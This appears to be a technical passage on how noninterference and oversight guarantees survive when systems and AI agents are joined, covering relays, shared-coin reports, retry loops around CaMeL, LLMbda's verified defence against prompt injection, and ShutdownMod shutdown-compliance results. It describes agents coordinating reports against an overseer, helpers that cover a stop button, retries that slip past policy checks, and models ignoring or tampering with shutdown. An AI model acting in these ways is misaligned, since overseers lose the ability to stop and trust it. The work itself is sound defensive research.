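The examples so far have had one agent and one operator. In practice, an agent may hand its report to a program that summarizes it, or exchange drafts with another agent before anyone reads the result. Showing that each part satisfies some version of noninterference doesn't always show that the whole system does. It depends on the version and on how the parts connect.

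### Three kinds of connection

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, distinguishes three ways to join two systems:

- **Product.** The systems run side by side and exchange nothing, like two agents that work for different operators.
- **Cascade.** The outputs of one system become inputs of the other, and nothing comes back. An agent whose report goes through a summarizer is an example.
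- **Feedback.** Each system's outputs become inputs of the other, as when an agent revises its report in response to a reviewer.

McLean shows that product and feedback are enough to build every other connection, given a dummy system that copies its inputs to its outputs.

### Two relays that fail only when connected

McCullough found two machines that each satisfy generalized noninterference but violate it once connected. Both pass on secret messages that the sink can't see.

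- **Relay A** sends out one secret message for each one it receives. When the sink enters "cancel", A eventually outputs "cancel" in reply. If it has sent as many secret messages as it has received at that moment, it may also output "nothing to cancel", but it doesn't have to.
- **Relay B** also sends out one secret message for each one it receives. When a "cancel" arrives and B's two counts are equal, it may output "nothing to cancel", but it doesn't have to.

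Each relay satisfies generalized noninterference on its own because an extra secret message never rules out "nothing to cancel". The relay could have forwarded the message before the "cancel", which would make the counts equal again. Generalized noninterference allows this adjustment because it doesn't restrict what the source sees.

When the relays are connected, A's secret messages and its "cancel" go to B, while B's secret messages go back to A. The source can enter messages only into A. If it enters none, both counts are zero in each relay, and the sink may see "nothing to cancel" from both. In a second case, the source enters one message.

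| Event | A: received, sent | B: received, sent | Relay with a message waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source enters a message | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | A |
| A sends it to B | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | B |
| B sends it back to A | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | A |
| A sends it to B again | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | B |

The message never leaves the loop, so one relay always has a message waiting. Whenever A outputs "cancel", that relay can't report "nothing to cancel". The sink can therefore no longer see both reports, and the joined system violates generalized noninterference. If an operator let a run continue only after seeing both reports, the source could keep the run from continuing by sending a single message.

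McLean attributes the failure to feedback. If B sent its messages out of the system instead of back to A, both relays could clear the message before the "cancel", and both reports would remain possible. More generally, a feedback loop eliminates many of the traces that possibilistic definitions require, because each system's outputs have to fit the other's inputs at every step. For any finite length of time, the relays have traces that contain the message and both reports and fit together that long, but no such traces fit together forever.

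The loop can also create a probabilistic influence where neither relay had one. Suppose each relay reports "nothing to cancel" half the time when its counts are equal, and is so fast on its own that it has always cleared its messages by the time the "cancel" comes. The source then has no effect on either relay alone. If one message is circulating in the joined system and is equally likely to be in either relay, the probabilities change as follows.

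| What the sink sees | No message | One message |
|---|---|---|
| Both reports | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only A's report | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only B's report | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neither report | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The total variation distance is 0.25, although it was zero for each relay alone. A sink that receives only one relay's output can still detect the influence, because the chance of that relay's report falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

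This example assumes that messages travel instantly. If a message spends some time between the relays, both relays can have equal counts when the "cancel" comes, and the joined system satisfies generalized noninterference again. But most of the influence remains. If the message is in transit only 2% of the time, the chance of seeing both reports is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005, compared with 0.25 when there is no message.

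### Why restrictiveness survives

McCullough proved that restrictive systems form a restrictive system when connected, even with feedback. The proof sorts the states of the joined system into groups. Two joined states belong to the same group if A's states look alike to the sink and B's states do too. Assuming that both machines always accept inputs, we can check each kind of event:

1. **The source enters a message.** It goes to one machine, which stays in its group, so the joined system does too.
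2. **One machine sends the other a secret message.** From any similar state, the sender can reach the same new group, though it may have to send more or fewer secret messages on the way. The receiver treats these messages as source inputs, so they don't change its group.
3. **One machine sends the other a visible message, such as "cancel".** The sender can send it from any similar state, perhaps after some secret messages. The receiver has to respond without any time to prepare, and restrictiveness guarantees that it can respond the same way from every state in its group.

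Relay B fails the test for visible inputs. A secret message takes it from "nothing waiting" to "one waiting", so those two states must be in the same group. But if "cancel" arrives immediately, B can report "nothing to cancel" only from "nothing waiting". Relay A doesn't have this problem because it controls when it outputs "cancel" and can clear its messages beforehand.

An agent that decides when to submit its work can finish hidden tasks first, so the submission needn't reveal them. But if an inspector can arrive at any time, the agent's hidden work may affect what the inspector finds. A developer who tested the agent only on submissions that the agent timed could miss this effect.

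### Which properties survive which connection

According to *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-threaded Programs*, McCullough proposed restrictiveness after observing that systems that each satisfy nondeducibility may not satisfy it once joined. Later work determined the extent to which the other definitions still hold when systems are joined.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition without feedback preserves noninterference. *How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) then proved that feedback is the only connection that can break generalized noninterference when every component satisfies it. The paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a system joined with feedback to satisfy the property.

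Three more definitions appear in these results:

- *Noninference* requires that deleting everything the source does and sees from a trace always leaves another possible trace.
- *Generalized noninference* requires only that every sink view remain possible with no source inputs. What the source sees may change.
- The *perfect security property*, which Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, introduced, requires that deleting all source events leaves a possible trace. It also requires that the sink's view remain possible after we insert any source event that the system could perform at that point, provided that no source events follow it.

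The perfect security property is weaker than separability because it lets the sink affect the source.

| Property | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Perfect security property | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Restrictiveness | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
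| Generalized noninference | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |

McLean originally concluded, wrongly, that a cascade of two systems satisfying generalized noninference also satisfies it. Zakinthinos and Lee traced the mistake to an unstated assumption about which traces the proof may combine, and McLean corrected it in a later version. McLean's other results still cover some cascades of systems with different properties. For instance, if one system satisfies separability and the other satisfies generalized noninference, their cascade satisfies generalized noninference.

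A property can be preserved however systems are connected and still be unsuitable for oversight. Separability rules out a working stop button, and McLean considers noninference too weak because it lets additional source inputs change what is visible at the sink. Restrictiveness and the perfect security property avoid both problems, but neither depends on how likely each outcome is.

### One lemma behind many results

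*On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) derived most of these results from one lemma. Its main idea is that inserting or deleting a source event in a trace often requires *corrections*, which are changes to other events that the definition doesn't protect. In Relay B, the correction for an extra secret message is to send one out before the "cancel".

When two systems are connected, a correction in one can change the inputs of the other. The lemma requires that no event serve as a correction for both systems. It then covers three situations:

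- **No correction in either system affects the other.** The systems can be joined without further conditions. This is always true of a product.
- **Corrections in one system affect the other, but not the reverse.** The affected system has to tolerate additional secret inputs. This explains why generalized noninterference survives a cascade.
- **Corrections go both ways.** Both systems have to tolerate additional secret inputs, even immediately before a visible input. In that case, they may correct only what comes after the visible input, apart from some limited exceptions.

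Relay B violates the last requirement because its correction has to come before the "cancel". Johnson and Thayer had already defined *forward correctability*, a property that satisfies this requirement and still holds after any connection. An earlier paper had described it as the weakest property of its kind that still holds. Mantel found a weaker one by dropping a requirement about deleting secret inputs immediately before visible ones and relaxing the matching requirement about inserting them.

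Mantel also showed that some components need no security proof at all. A component that never handles protected events, or never takes part in anything the sink can see, satisfies most of these definitions automatically. An untrusted program can therefore join the source's side of a system, provided that it has no direct route to the sink. (Some definitions, including generalized noninterference, also require that the program always accept inputs.)

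Developers could organize a team of agents so that everything the agents send to the operator passes through one recorder, and then concentrate their proofs on that recorder. They would also have to show that the agents have no other route to the operator, such as a shared folder that the operator reads.

### When the machines run at different speeds

There are fewer general results for probabilistic noninterference. Gray proved that joining two P-restrictive machines produces a P-restrictive system if the machines have no events in common and run at the same constant rate. Each machine then takes the next step with probability 1/2. If a step looks the same to the sink from two similar states of one machine, it still looks the same in the joined system, because joining halves its probability in both cases.

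The condition about separate events severely limits the theorem. Machines with no events in common can't send each other messages, so the theorem covers only a kind of product, not a cascade or a feedback loop.

Gray explained why a more general theorem was difficult. Suppose one machine outputs only 1s and another outputs only 0s. In the joined system, the chance that the next output is a 1 depends on the machines' relative speeds, and Gray's model doesn't include time. If the first machine runs three times as fast as the second, 75% of the outputs are 1s. If secret work slows it to the second machine's speed, only 50% are. The source then influences the sink, although each machine's own outputs never change.

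Later work on probabilities looked for ways to compare leaks that still hold when a program becomes part of a larger one. Comparing programs by the chance that an observer guesses the secret in one try doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. One program reveals whether it is 0, and another reveals whether it is odd. An observer who sees the output of either program can guess the secret correctly half the time. If each program is followed by a step that reveals whether the secret is at least 2, the observer can guess correctly three quarters of the time with the first program and every time with the second.

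| Program | Chance of a correct guess, alone | With the added step |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals whether the secret is 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Reveals whether the secret is odd | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two programs looked equally safe, but a designer who swapped one for the other could expose the secret completely. McIver, Meinicke and Morgan found the most permissive way of ranking programs that agrees with the chance of a correct guess and still holds when the programs are placed inside a larger one. It compares the beliefs an observer might hold after each program runs, and the probability of each belief. One program ranks as at least as safe as a second if merging some of the beliefs possible after the second gives those possible after the first. For example, merging the beliefs "odd" and "even" gives the single belief that remains after a program that reveals nothing. Neither program in the table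 can be obtained from the other this way, so the method ranks neither above the other.

With this ranking, designers can analyze parts of a protocol separately and then combine them. The original ranking covers programs with probabilities but no nondeterminism, and *A Kantorovich-Monadic Powerdomain for Information Hiding, with Probability and Nondeterminism* (2012) extends it to programs with both. But the original result applies to steps that run one after another in a program, not to machines that react to each other through feedback.

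### Two harmless reports that share a coin

A combination can also fail without feedback. Suppose a = 1 if an agent has damaged a file and a = 0 if it hasn't. Another program tosses a fair coin and records the result as k, which is 0 or 1. One agent reports a xor k and another reports k.

| Damage a | Coin k | First report, a xor k | Second report, k | Do the reports differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
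| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Each report is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of a, so each satisfies probabilistic noninterference with a as the source and that report as the sink. But an overseer who stops the run when the reports differ stops exactly when a is 1, so the damage completely determines the overseer's decision.

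The example doesn't contradict McLean's theorem about products. In a product, every trace of one system can occur with every trace of the other. The shared coin rules out half of these combinations. If the agents used separate fair coins, the reports would differ half the time with or without damage, and the influence would disappear.

Even a slight correlation between the coins lets a influence whether the overseer stops. If two fair coins match with probability c, the overseer stops with probability c when a is 1 and 1 − c when a is 0. The total variation distance between the two cases is |2c − 1|, so coins that match 55% of the time give a distance of 0.10.

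In this example, the influence helps the overseer because the stops happen exactly when there is damage. Agents could use the same arrangement to coordinate against an overseer. Copies of one model may share a random seed or a stored file, and could use it to make their reports agree without exchanging a message. To rule this out, a developer has to test the reports together or show that the agents' random choices are independent.

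### Adding up the tolerances

The bound of nε over n decisions also applies to n outputs from several systems, and its proof gives a tighter limit. The proof assumes that, given anything the sink may have seen so far, changing the source's strategy changes the distribution of the next output by at most ε in total variation distance.

To bound the total effect, imagine two copies of the whole system, one for each source strategy. As long as the sink has seen the same things in both, we can link their random choices so that the next outputs match with probability at least 1 − ε. All n outputs then match with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the total variation distance between the two complete views is at most

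1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

If the steps have different tolerances, the simpler bound is their sum, ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ. For example, if five agents each make one report that may change the distribution by at most 0.01, the team can change it by at most 0.05.

The exact bound can be much smaller than nε. With ε = 0.01 and 100 decisions, nε is 1, which guarantees nothing, while the exact bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Some systems reach the exact bound. For example, if an operator stops 1% of runs after full reports and none after selective ones, the chance of at least one stop in 100 independent runs is about 0.63 with full reports and zero with selective ones.

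The condition "given anything the sink may have seen so far" is essential. In the shared-coin example, each report alone has a tolerance of zero. But once the overseer has seen k, the report "a xor k" reveals a exactly, so its tolerance is 1. A developer who tests each agent separately and adds up the results will get zero and miss the influence.

A cascade is simpler. If a summarizer receives the sink's view and nothing else that depends on the source, it can't increase the total variation distance, because any difference in the summaries has to come from a difference in the view. This argument no longer applies if the summarizer can also read the agent's private notes.

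### A retry loop outside the guarantee

A composition can also include ordinary code around a protected system. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an example in CaMeL, which protects AI agents by tracking where their data comes from. CaMeL checks the agent's program as it runs and blocks actions that would violate its security policy. If the program fails, a loop outside the tracked part runs it again.

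Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run can leak one bit. Many definitions tolerate this leak because they ignore whether a program finishes. That is reasonable for one run, but the outer loop can observe the result and start another run that tests a different bit, with no limit on the number of runs. Ten runs are enough to reveal a secret with 1,024 possible values.

The same structure can weaken a check on an agent's actions. Suppose a policy check wrongly approves a dangerous action 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. If a loop lets the agent try ten times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer can limit the number of attempts or include the loop in the system that the guarantee covers, as Garby and colleagues do in their verified program.

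### Interrupting one of several learners

Interrupting one AI agent in a team can also affect the others. This can happen when agents learn by trial and error from rewards and a person sometimes overrides an agent's action. Researchers first studied *safe interruptibility* in single agents, asking how an agent could learn without such interruptions changing what it learns to do. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues extended the question to several agents in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

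The condition has two parts. First, interruptions must not prevent the agents from trying every action in every situation. Second, the probability of interruption must not affect how any agent updates its estimates, when the agents' current estimates, situation and actions are held fixed. The second part resembles probabilistic noninterference, with the probability of interruption as the source and the agents' learning as the sink.

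A small game shows how the condition can fail. Two agents each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. While they explore, each is equally likely to pick left or right, so an agent that tracks only its own choices learns that both are worth 0.5 on average. A person then starts interrupting one agent in 40% of the rounds and making it go right.

| What the other agent learns from | Average reward for left | Average reward for right |
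|---|---|---|
| All rounds, without interruptions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All rounds, with interruptions | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Only the rounds without an interruption | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The other agent learns to prefer right, even though nobody interrupted it. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that agents that see each other's actions can avoid this problem with a suitable learning rule, because they keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions. Agents that see only their own actions generally can't. They can satisfy the condition if they discard every round in which any agent was interrupted, but then every agent has to know about every interruption.

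The condition keeps the overseer's interruptions from affecting what the agents learn. It doesn't limit the agents' influence on when the overseer interrupts, which is the main concern with a stop button. A team of agents could satisfy the condition and still send selective reports that make interruptions less likely.

### The helpers that an indifferent agent builds

An agent may also create the other systems, for example by starting helper programs. Soares and colleagues want people to keep the ability to shut an agent down even as it creates new subsystems, but an agent that is indifferent to its own shutdown doesn't necessarily preserve this ability.

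Suppose an agent can build one of three helpers. The first leaves the stop button alone and halts when somebody presses it. The second also halts when somebody presses the button, but covers the button in nearly every run. The third ignores the button and keeps running. Continuing is worth 10 with the first helper and 10.01 with either of the others, because they are slightly easier to build.

The utility of shutting down is 1 if the agent and its helper both halt, and 0 otherwise. As before, a utility-indifferent agent counts only the runs in which the button is not pressed. A causally indifferent agent here gives equal weight to the button being pressed and not pressed.

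| Helper | Score for a utility-indifferent agent | Score for a causally indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Halts and leaves the button alone | 10 | 5.5 |
| Halts but covers the button | 10.01 | 5.505 |
| Ignores the button | 10.01 | 5.005 |

The utility-indifferent agent prefers either faulty helper to the careful one because its compensation makes up for whatever it loses in a shutdown, including what it loses when the helper keeps running. The causally indifferent agent rejects the helper that ignores the button because half of the agent's score depends on a complete shutdown. It would not have this reason if the shutdown score counted only the agent's own shutdown.

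The causally indifferent agent still prefers the helper that covers the button, just as it preferred the cleanup job that covered it. Indifference gives the agent a reason to build helpers that obey the button, but not to prevent them from interfering with the button.

A tolerance on changes in the probability of a press would rule out the helper that covers the button, if the tolerance included the effects of helpers and the agent correctly predicted that the helper would cover the button. The tolerance also has to apply to all the helpers together. If each of 100 helpers may lower the probability of a press by 0.01, together they could lower it from 1 to 0.

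## What can be proved and what can be tested

A tolerance is useful only if someone can check that a system stays within it. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, which no single run can satisfy or violate, so a proof or a test has to compare runs.

### Two copies side by side

We can check some versions of noninterference one trace at a time if we run two copies of the machine together, as in the unwinding proof. For deterministic noninterference, one copy receives every command and the other receives only the operator's. We then check that the operator's two screens match throughout each trace of the pair, instead of comparing two traces of one machine.

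A *model checker*, a program that searches a machine's states for violations, can check this rule. In the delaying machine, where a postponement makes the next press of the stop button fail, it finds a violation in two steps:

1. "Postpone" takes the pair of copies from (Running, Running) to (Postponed, Running).
2. "Stop" takes the pair to (Running, Halted), where one screen shows "running" and the other "halted".

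The direct machine, where "stop" always works, can reach only the pairs (Running, Running), (Postponed, Running) and (Halted, Halted). The screens match in all three, so they match after command sequences of every length. A machine with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs. Unlike an unwinding proof, the search doesn't require anyone to find a suitable grouping of the states. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) recounts that researchers used standard model checkers for noninterference before they had special logics for hyperproperties.

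### What an algorithm can decide

Two copies are not enough for generalized noninterference, which requires a third trace to exist for any two traces of the system. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced a logic called HyperLTL that can express such conditions. It extends a standard logic for single traces with the phrases "for all traces" and "there exists a trace". Generalized noninterference then becomes:

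for all traces t₁ and t₂, there exists a trace t₃ such that, at every step, t₃ has the source's inputs from t₁ and the sink's view from t₂.

One algorithm can check any HyperLTL formula on a machine with finitely many states. An earlier method by van der Meyden and Zhang needed a customized algorithm for each policy, according to *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013). But the general algorithm can be extremely slow, because each switch between "for all" and "there exists" in the formula can add another exponential to its running time. For a closely related logic, *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) found that no fixed number of exponentials can bound the running time for all formulas.

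HyperLTL compares traces step by step, which suits an operator who can time events. If the operator sees only the order of events, a checker must match events that happen at different times. *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts* (2025) reports that checking is undecidable for the logics designed to do this, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Some restricted versions are decidable.

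*HyperPCTL* (2018) introduced a logic that can express probabilistic noninterference and an algorithm for checking it on Markov chains, in which the current state fixes the probability of each next state. This works if the source has a short list of fixed behaviors to compare. The strategy-based definition also covers sources that choose as they go, which requires a Markov decision process, a model that combines known probabilities with choices that are left open. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduced a logic for these models. Checking formulas in this logic is undecidable in general, but the paper provides methods that can prove or refute many formulas of practical interest.

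Ordinary programs raise a more basic problem. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program eventually finishes. O'Neill and colleagues point out that this *halting problem* reduces to checking noninterference. For example, take any program P that has no inputs or outputs and build a new program that does the following:

1. It takes a number x from the source.
2. It runs P.
3. It shows x to the sink.

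For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P and then sends the secret x to the sink. The sink receives x if P finishes and nothing if P runs forever, so the new program satisfies noninterference exactly when P never finishes. An algorithm that decided noninterference for all programs would therefore also solve the halting problem. The same construction works for the possibilistic and probabilistic versions.

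### Proving equal probabilities without computing them

Since no algorithm can classify every program correctly, a practical checker can accept only safe programs and reject some safe ones as well. O'Neill and colleagues do this with a *type system*, a set of rules that a program's text must follow. Each variable gets the type "source" or "sink", and the main rules are:

- A value that depends on a source variable also has the source type.
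- The program may show the sink only values of the sink type.
- If a source value decides which branch of the program runs, neither branch may change a sink variable or communicate with the sink.
- A source value may not decide whether a loop continues.
- If the program makes a random choice, both options must follow the rules. Their odds don't matter.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that every program that follows these rules satisfies probabilistic noninterference. The rules prevent the source from affecting which sink-visible choices the program makes, what odds it uses or what it shows afterwards. Each sink trace therefore has the same probability under every source strategy, and checking the rules doesn't require calculating that probability.

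| Program | Satisfies probabilistic noninterference? | Type system accepts it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the sink a fair coin toss | Yes | Yes |
| P4, odds of 0.99 or 0.01 depending on the source's number | No | No |
| P4 with both odds changed to 0.5 | Yes | No |
| P1, with the pad hidden from the source | Yes | No |

The last two programs are safe because of their particular probabilities, which the rules do not take into account. A designer who needs encryption therefore has to prove its safety some other way.

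Researchers have also proved noninterference for whole systems. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2013, a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code keeps programs from influencing each other except through permitted channels. The proof doesn't cover influence through timing.

### A verified program around a language model

LLMbda, a small programming language by Garby and colleagues, applies this approach to AI agents. An agent's program written in LLMbda can prompt a language model and run code that the model writes. The language's main purpose is to stop *prompt injection*, in which a web page or file contains instructions that the agent treats as its user's.

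Every value in LLMbda can carry the labels "untrusted" and "secret". A value computed from others receives all their labels, and anything the program does because of a labeled value receives that value's labels. A conversation with the model is also labeled, and code the model generates runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. The program checks the labels before a sensitive action such as a payment.

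Labels can fail in subtle ways. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, whose retry loop can leak a secret one bit at a time, also misses a leak that researchers have known about since the 1970s. In outline, the leaking program does the following:

1. It sets two variables, *rich* and *temp*, to true.
2. If the secret bank balance is above a threshold, it sets *temp* to false.
3. If *temp* is true, it sets *rich* to false.
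4. If *rich* is true, it sends an email.

When the balance is high, *temp* becomes secret and false, so the program skips the change to *rich*. CaMeL labels a variable only when the program changes it, so *rich* stays public and the email goes out. When the balance is low, no email goes out, so whether the email is sent reveals whether the balance is high or low.

In LLMbda, the conversation is the part of the program's state that can change. If a secret value determines whether the program adds a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program before it adds the message. Stopping can itself reveal one bit.

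### A definition that allows for unfinished runs

Garby and colleagues therefore prove *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*, which lets hidden inputs affect whether a program finishes. Take two starting points that look the same to an observer. Write μ₀(v) and μ₁(v) for the probabilities that the program finishes and shows the observer v. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or fail a label check. The definition requires a third function ω, whose values add up to at most 1, such that

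μ₀(v) ≤ ω(v) and μ₁(v) ≤ ω(v) for every v.

The smallest candidate for ω takes the larger of the two probabilities at each v, so the condition is the same as

Σ max(μ₀(v), μ₁(v)) ≤ 1.

Here are three programs that can show A, show B or never finish.

| Program | First start: A, B | Second start: A, B | Sum of the larger values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.9 | Passes |
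| Y | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.1 | Fails |
| Z | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 1.0 | Passes |

Program Y always finishes, and for such programs the definition requires exactly equal probabilities. In program Z, the hidden input's only effect is to make the program run forever when it would otherwise have shown B. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, which turned out to be the wrong definition. It would reject Z, because A makes up half of the finished runs from the first start and all of them from the second.

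The definition also limits how much the observer can learn. Let d₀ and d₁ be the probabilities that the program doesn't finish from each start. Then

½ Σ |μ₀(v) − μ₁(v)| = Σ max(μ₀(v), μ₁(v)) − ½(1 − d₀) − ½(1 − d₁) ≤ (d₀ + d₁)/2.

If the program fails to finish 2% of the time from either starting state, the gap is at most 0.02. But the gap does not measure what an observer could learn from waiting and receiving nothing. In oversight, an agent that could stop an alarm from ever sounding might satisfy the definition, so a designer would need a separate guarantee that the alarm program finishes.

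To prove that every LLMbda program meets the definition, Garby and colleagues construct ω with a second, imaginary interpreter. This interpreter skips any computation whose label the observer isn't allowed to see and returns a dummy value instead. Because it skips everything that depends on the difference between the two starting points, its output probabilities are the same from both. They are also at least as large as the real interpreter's, because the imaginary one finishes at least as often. The definition requires ω to have both properties.

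Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the argument. The interpreter that queries the model is itself written in Lean, so the theorem covers the code that runs. Another proof connects this code to the probabilities in the theorem, assuming that each response from the model is an independent random draw that depends only on the conversation so far. A server that reuses computations from other customers' requests may not satisfy this assumption exactly.

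### Endorsement and the model's judgment

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, such as reading an email and using its category as the subject of a reply. LLMbda allows this through an explicit *endorse* command. If the program accepts only eight categories, the email's sender can influence the subject by at most three bits. Endorsement removes only the "untrusted" label, and Garby and colleagues prove that it can't expose secrets, whatever untrusted data an attacker supplies.

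An agent called Randori first debugs its code in an artificial world that contains no real data, so that untrusted data can't influence the code. It was tested on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with planted attacks. The test combined 16 tasks with nine attacks, three models and three repetitions, and Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. The results with GPT-5.2 were as follows, counting only completed runs for CaMeL.

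| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |

CaMeL resisted nearly every attack even with its checks off, so this benchmark is a better measure of usefulness than of security. Garby and colleagues explain that in about two thirds of the pairs of tasks and attacks, the attack is easy to resist because it needs an action that never appears in the agent's plan. Checks also made another system, *SPA*, much less useful. They reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but task completion fell from 53% to 29%.

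Both attacks that succeeded against Randori used the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file. The agent endorsed the file's contents and paid. The theorem still held because it covers the program around the model, not the model's judgment about what to endorse.

The theorem also doesn't cover the model's choice of what to report. An agent can write a selective report using only trusted, public data and still pass every label check. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. If a model makes the right decision 99% of the time, an attacker can still exploit the other 1%.

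### What samples can show

If nobody can prove how a model or an operator will decide, a tester can still run the system many times. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) tests probabilistic conditions this way, treating each as a hypothesis, because exact calculations often need too much time and memory.

The definition determines what samples can show. Suppose the operator can only stop or continue. If a tester has seen both decisions after full reports and both after selective ones, then both are possible after either kind of report, so four runs can be enough to confirm possibilistic noninterference for these two choices. But no number of runs can refute it, because a decision that hasn't appeared yet may just be rare.

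Tests can provide strong evidence against probabilistic noninterference, but they can't confirm it. If the operator stops 30 of 100 runs after full reports and 2 of 100 after selective ones, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But equal counts wouldn't show that the probabilities of stopping are exactly equal, because a small enough difference would usually produce similar counts.

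| Definition | Can samples confirm it? | Can samples refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilistic | Yes, if every outcome appears after every choice | No |
| Probabilistic, exact | No | Yes, with a small chance of error |
| Probabilistic, with a tolerance | Yes, with a small chance of error | Yes, with a small chance of error |

The tolerance version is therefore the most useful for testing, although it can take a huge number of runs to tell whether a gap very close to the tolerance is above or below it.

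To detect a change in a rate from p₁ to p₂, a tester needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs in each condition. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| Rates to distinguish | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 30% and 2% | 23 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,150 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
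| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

A system that never fails in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. If its failure rate is p, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% once p is above about 3/n. So 3,000 runs without a failure bound the rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

These formulas assume independent runs. With two of the three models, Garby and colleagues' Randori agent resisted all 141 of the harder attacked runs, but those runs were three repetitions of 47 task-attack pairs. Garby and colleagues counted only the 47 pairs as independent, which put the lower limit on the resistance rate at 92.4%. Treating all 141 runs as independent would have raised it to 97.3%.

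### Systems that nobody can reset

Testing is even harder if the tester can't reset the system to its starting state. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* proves two limits on what a tester can learn from seeing only inputs and outputs.

- **No such test can prove interference.** Any record that seems to show the source affecting the sink could also come from a system that produces the same outputs whatever the inputs are.
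- **No such test can prove noninterference.** A system that showed no influence might have responded to an input that the tester didn't try. (This holds whenever the source has at least two inputs and the sink at least two outputs.)

Both limits apply even if the system is deterministic and the tester sees every input and output. They apply to a human operator because nobody can make a person forget the first report before reading the second.

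Randomized experiments can still provide evidence despite these limits. Suppose a tester takes 20 similar tasks, randomly chooses 10 for full reports and gives the other 10 selective reports. The operator stops five runs, all after full reports. If the reports made no difference, the operator would have stopped the same five runs under any assignment. Only 252 of the 15,504 ways to pick five tasks from 20 use only tasks with full reports, so the chance of this result would be about 1.6%. The same paper recommends this method, called a *permutation test*, for systems whose inner workings are unknown, because it doesn't need a model of how the system makes decisions.

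### Testing whether agents stop

Developers can also test whether a stop request influences the agent, as it should. In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues published ShutdownMod, which inserts stop requests into recorded agent sessions. They tested each of seven models on 50 sessions from each of three sources, using six wordings of the request at ten positions in each session, for a total of 3,000 tests per model and source. The table shows how often each model failed to comply. The last column comes from a smaller experiment in which agents could not check the operator's signature.

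| Model | Software bug fixes | Command-line tasks | Developer conversations | Command-line tasks, no signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

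Without signatures, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the agent kept working without postponing or refusing. The wording that caused the most failures in these runs was a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, followed by an order to stop. Kimi treated one such order as a reason to hurry and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Four models had no failures in 3,000 developer-conversation tests. If those tests were independent, each model's failure rate would be below about 0.1%. But the tests came from only 50 conversations. If each conversation is counted once, the results show only that fewer than about 6% of such conversations would produce a failure.

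ShutdownMod measures whether an agent obeys shutdown requests, but not whether those requests are independent of the agent's behavior. The researchers decided when each request would arrive, so the agent had no chance to prevent it. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would appear fully compliant. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the agent's working environment, and cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with such a mechanism to finish a task.

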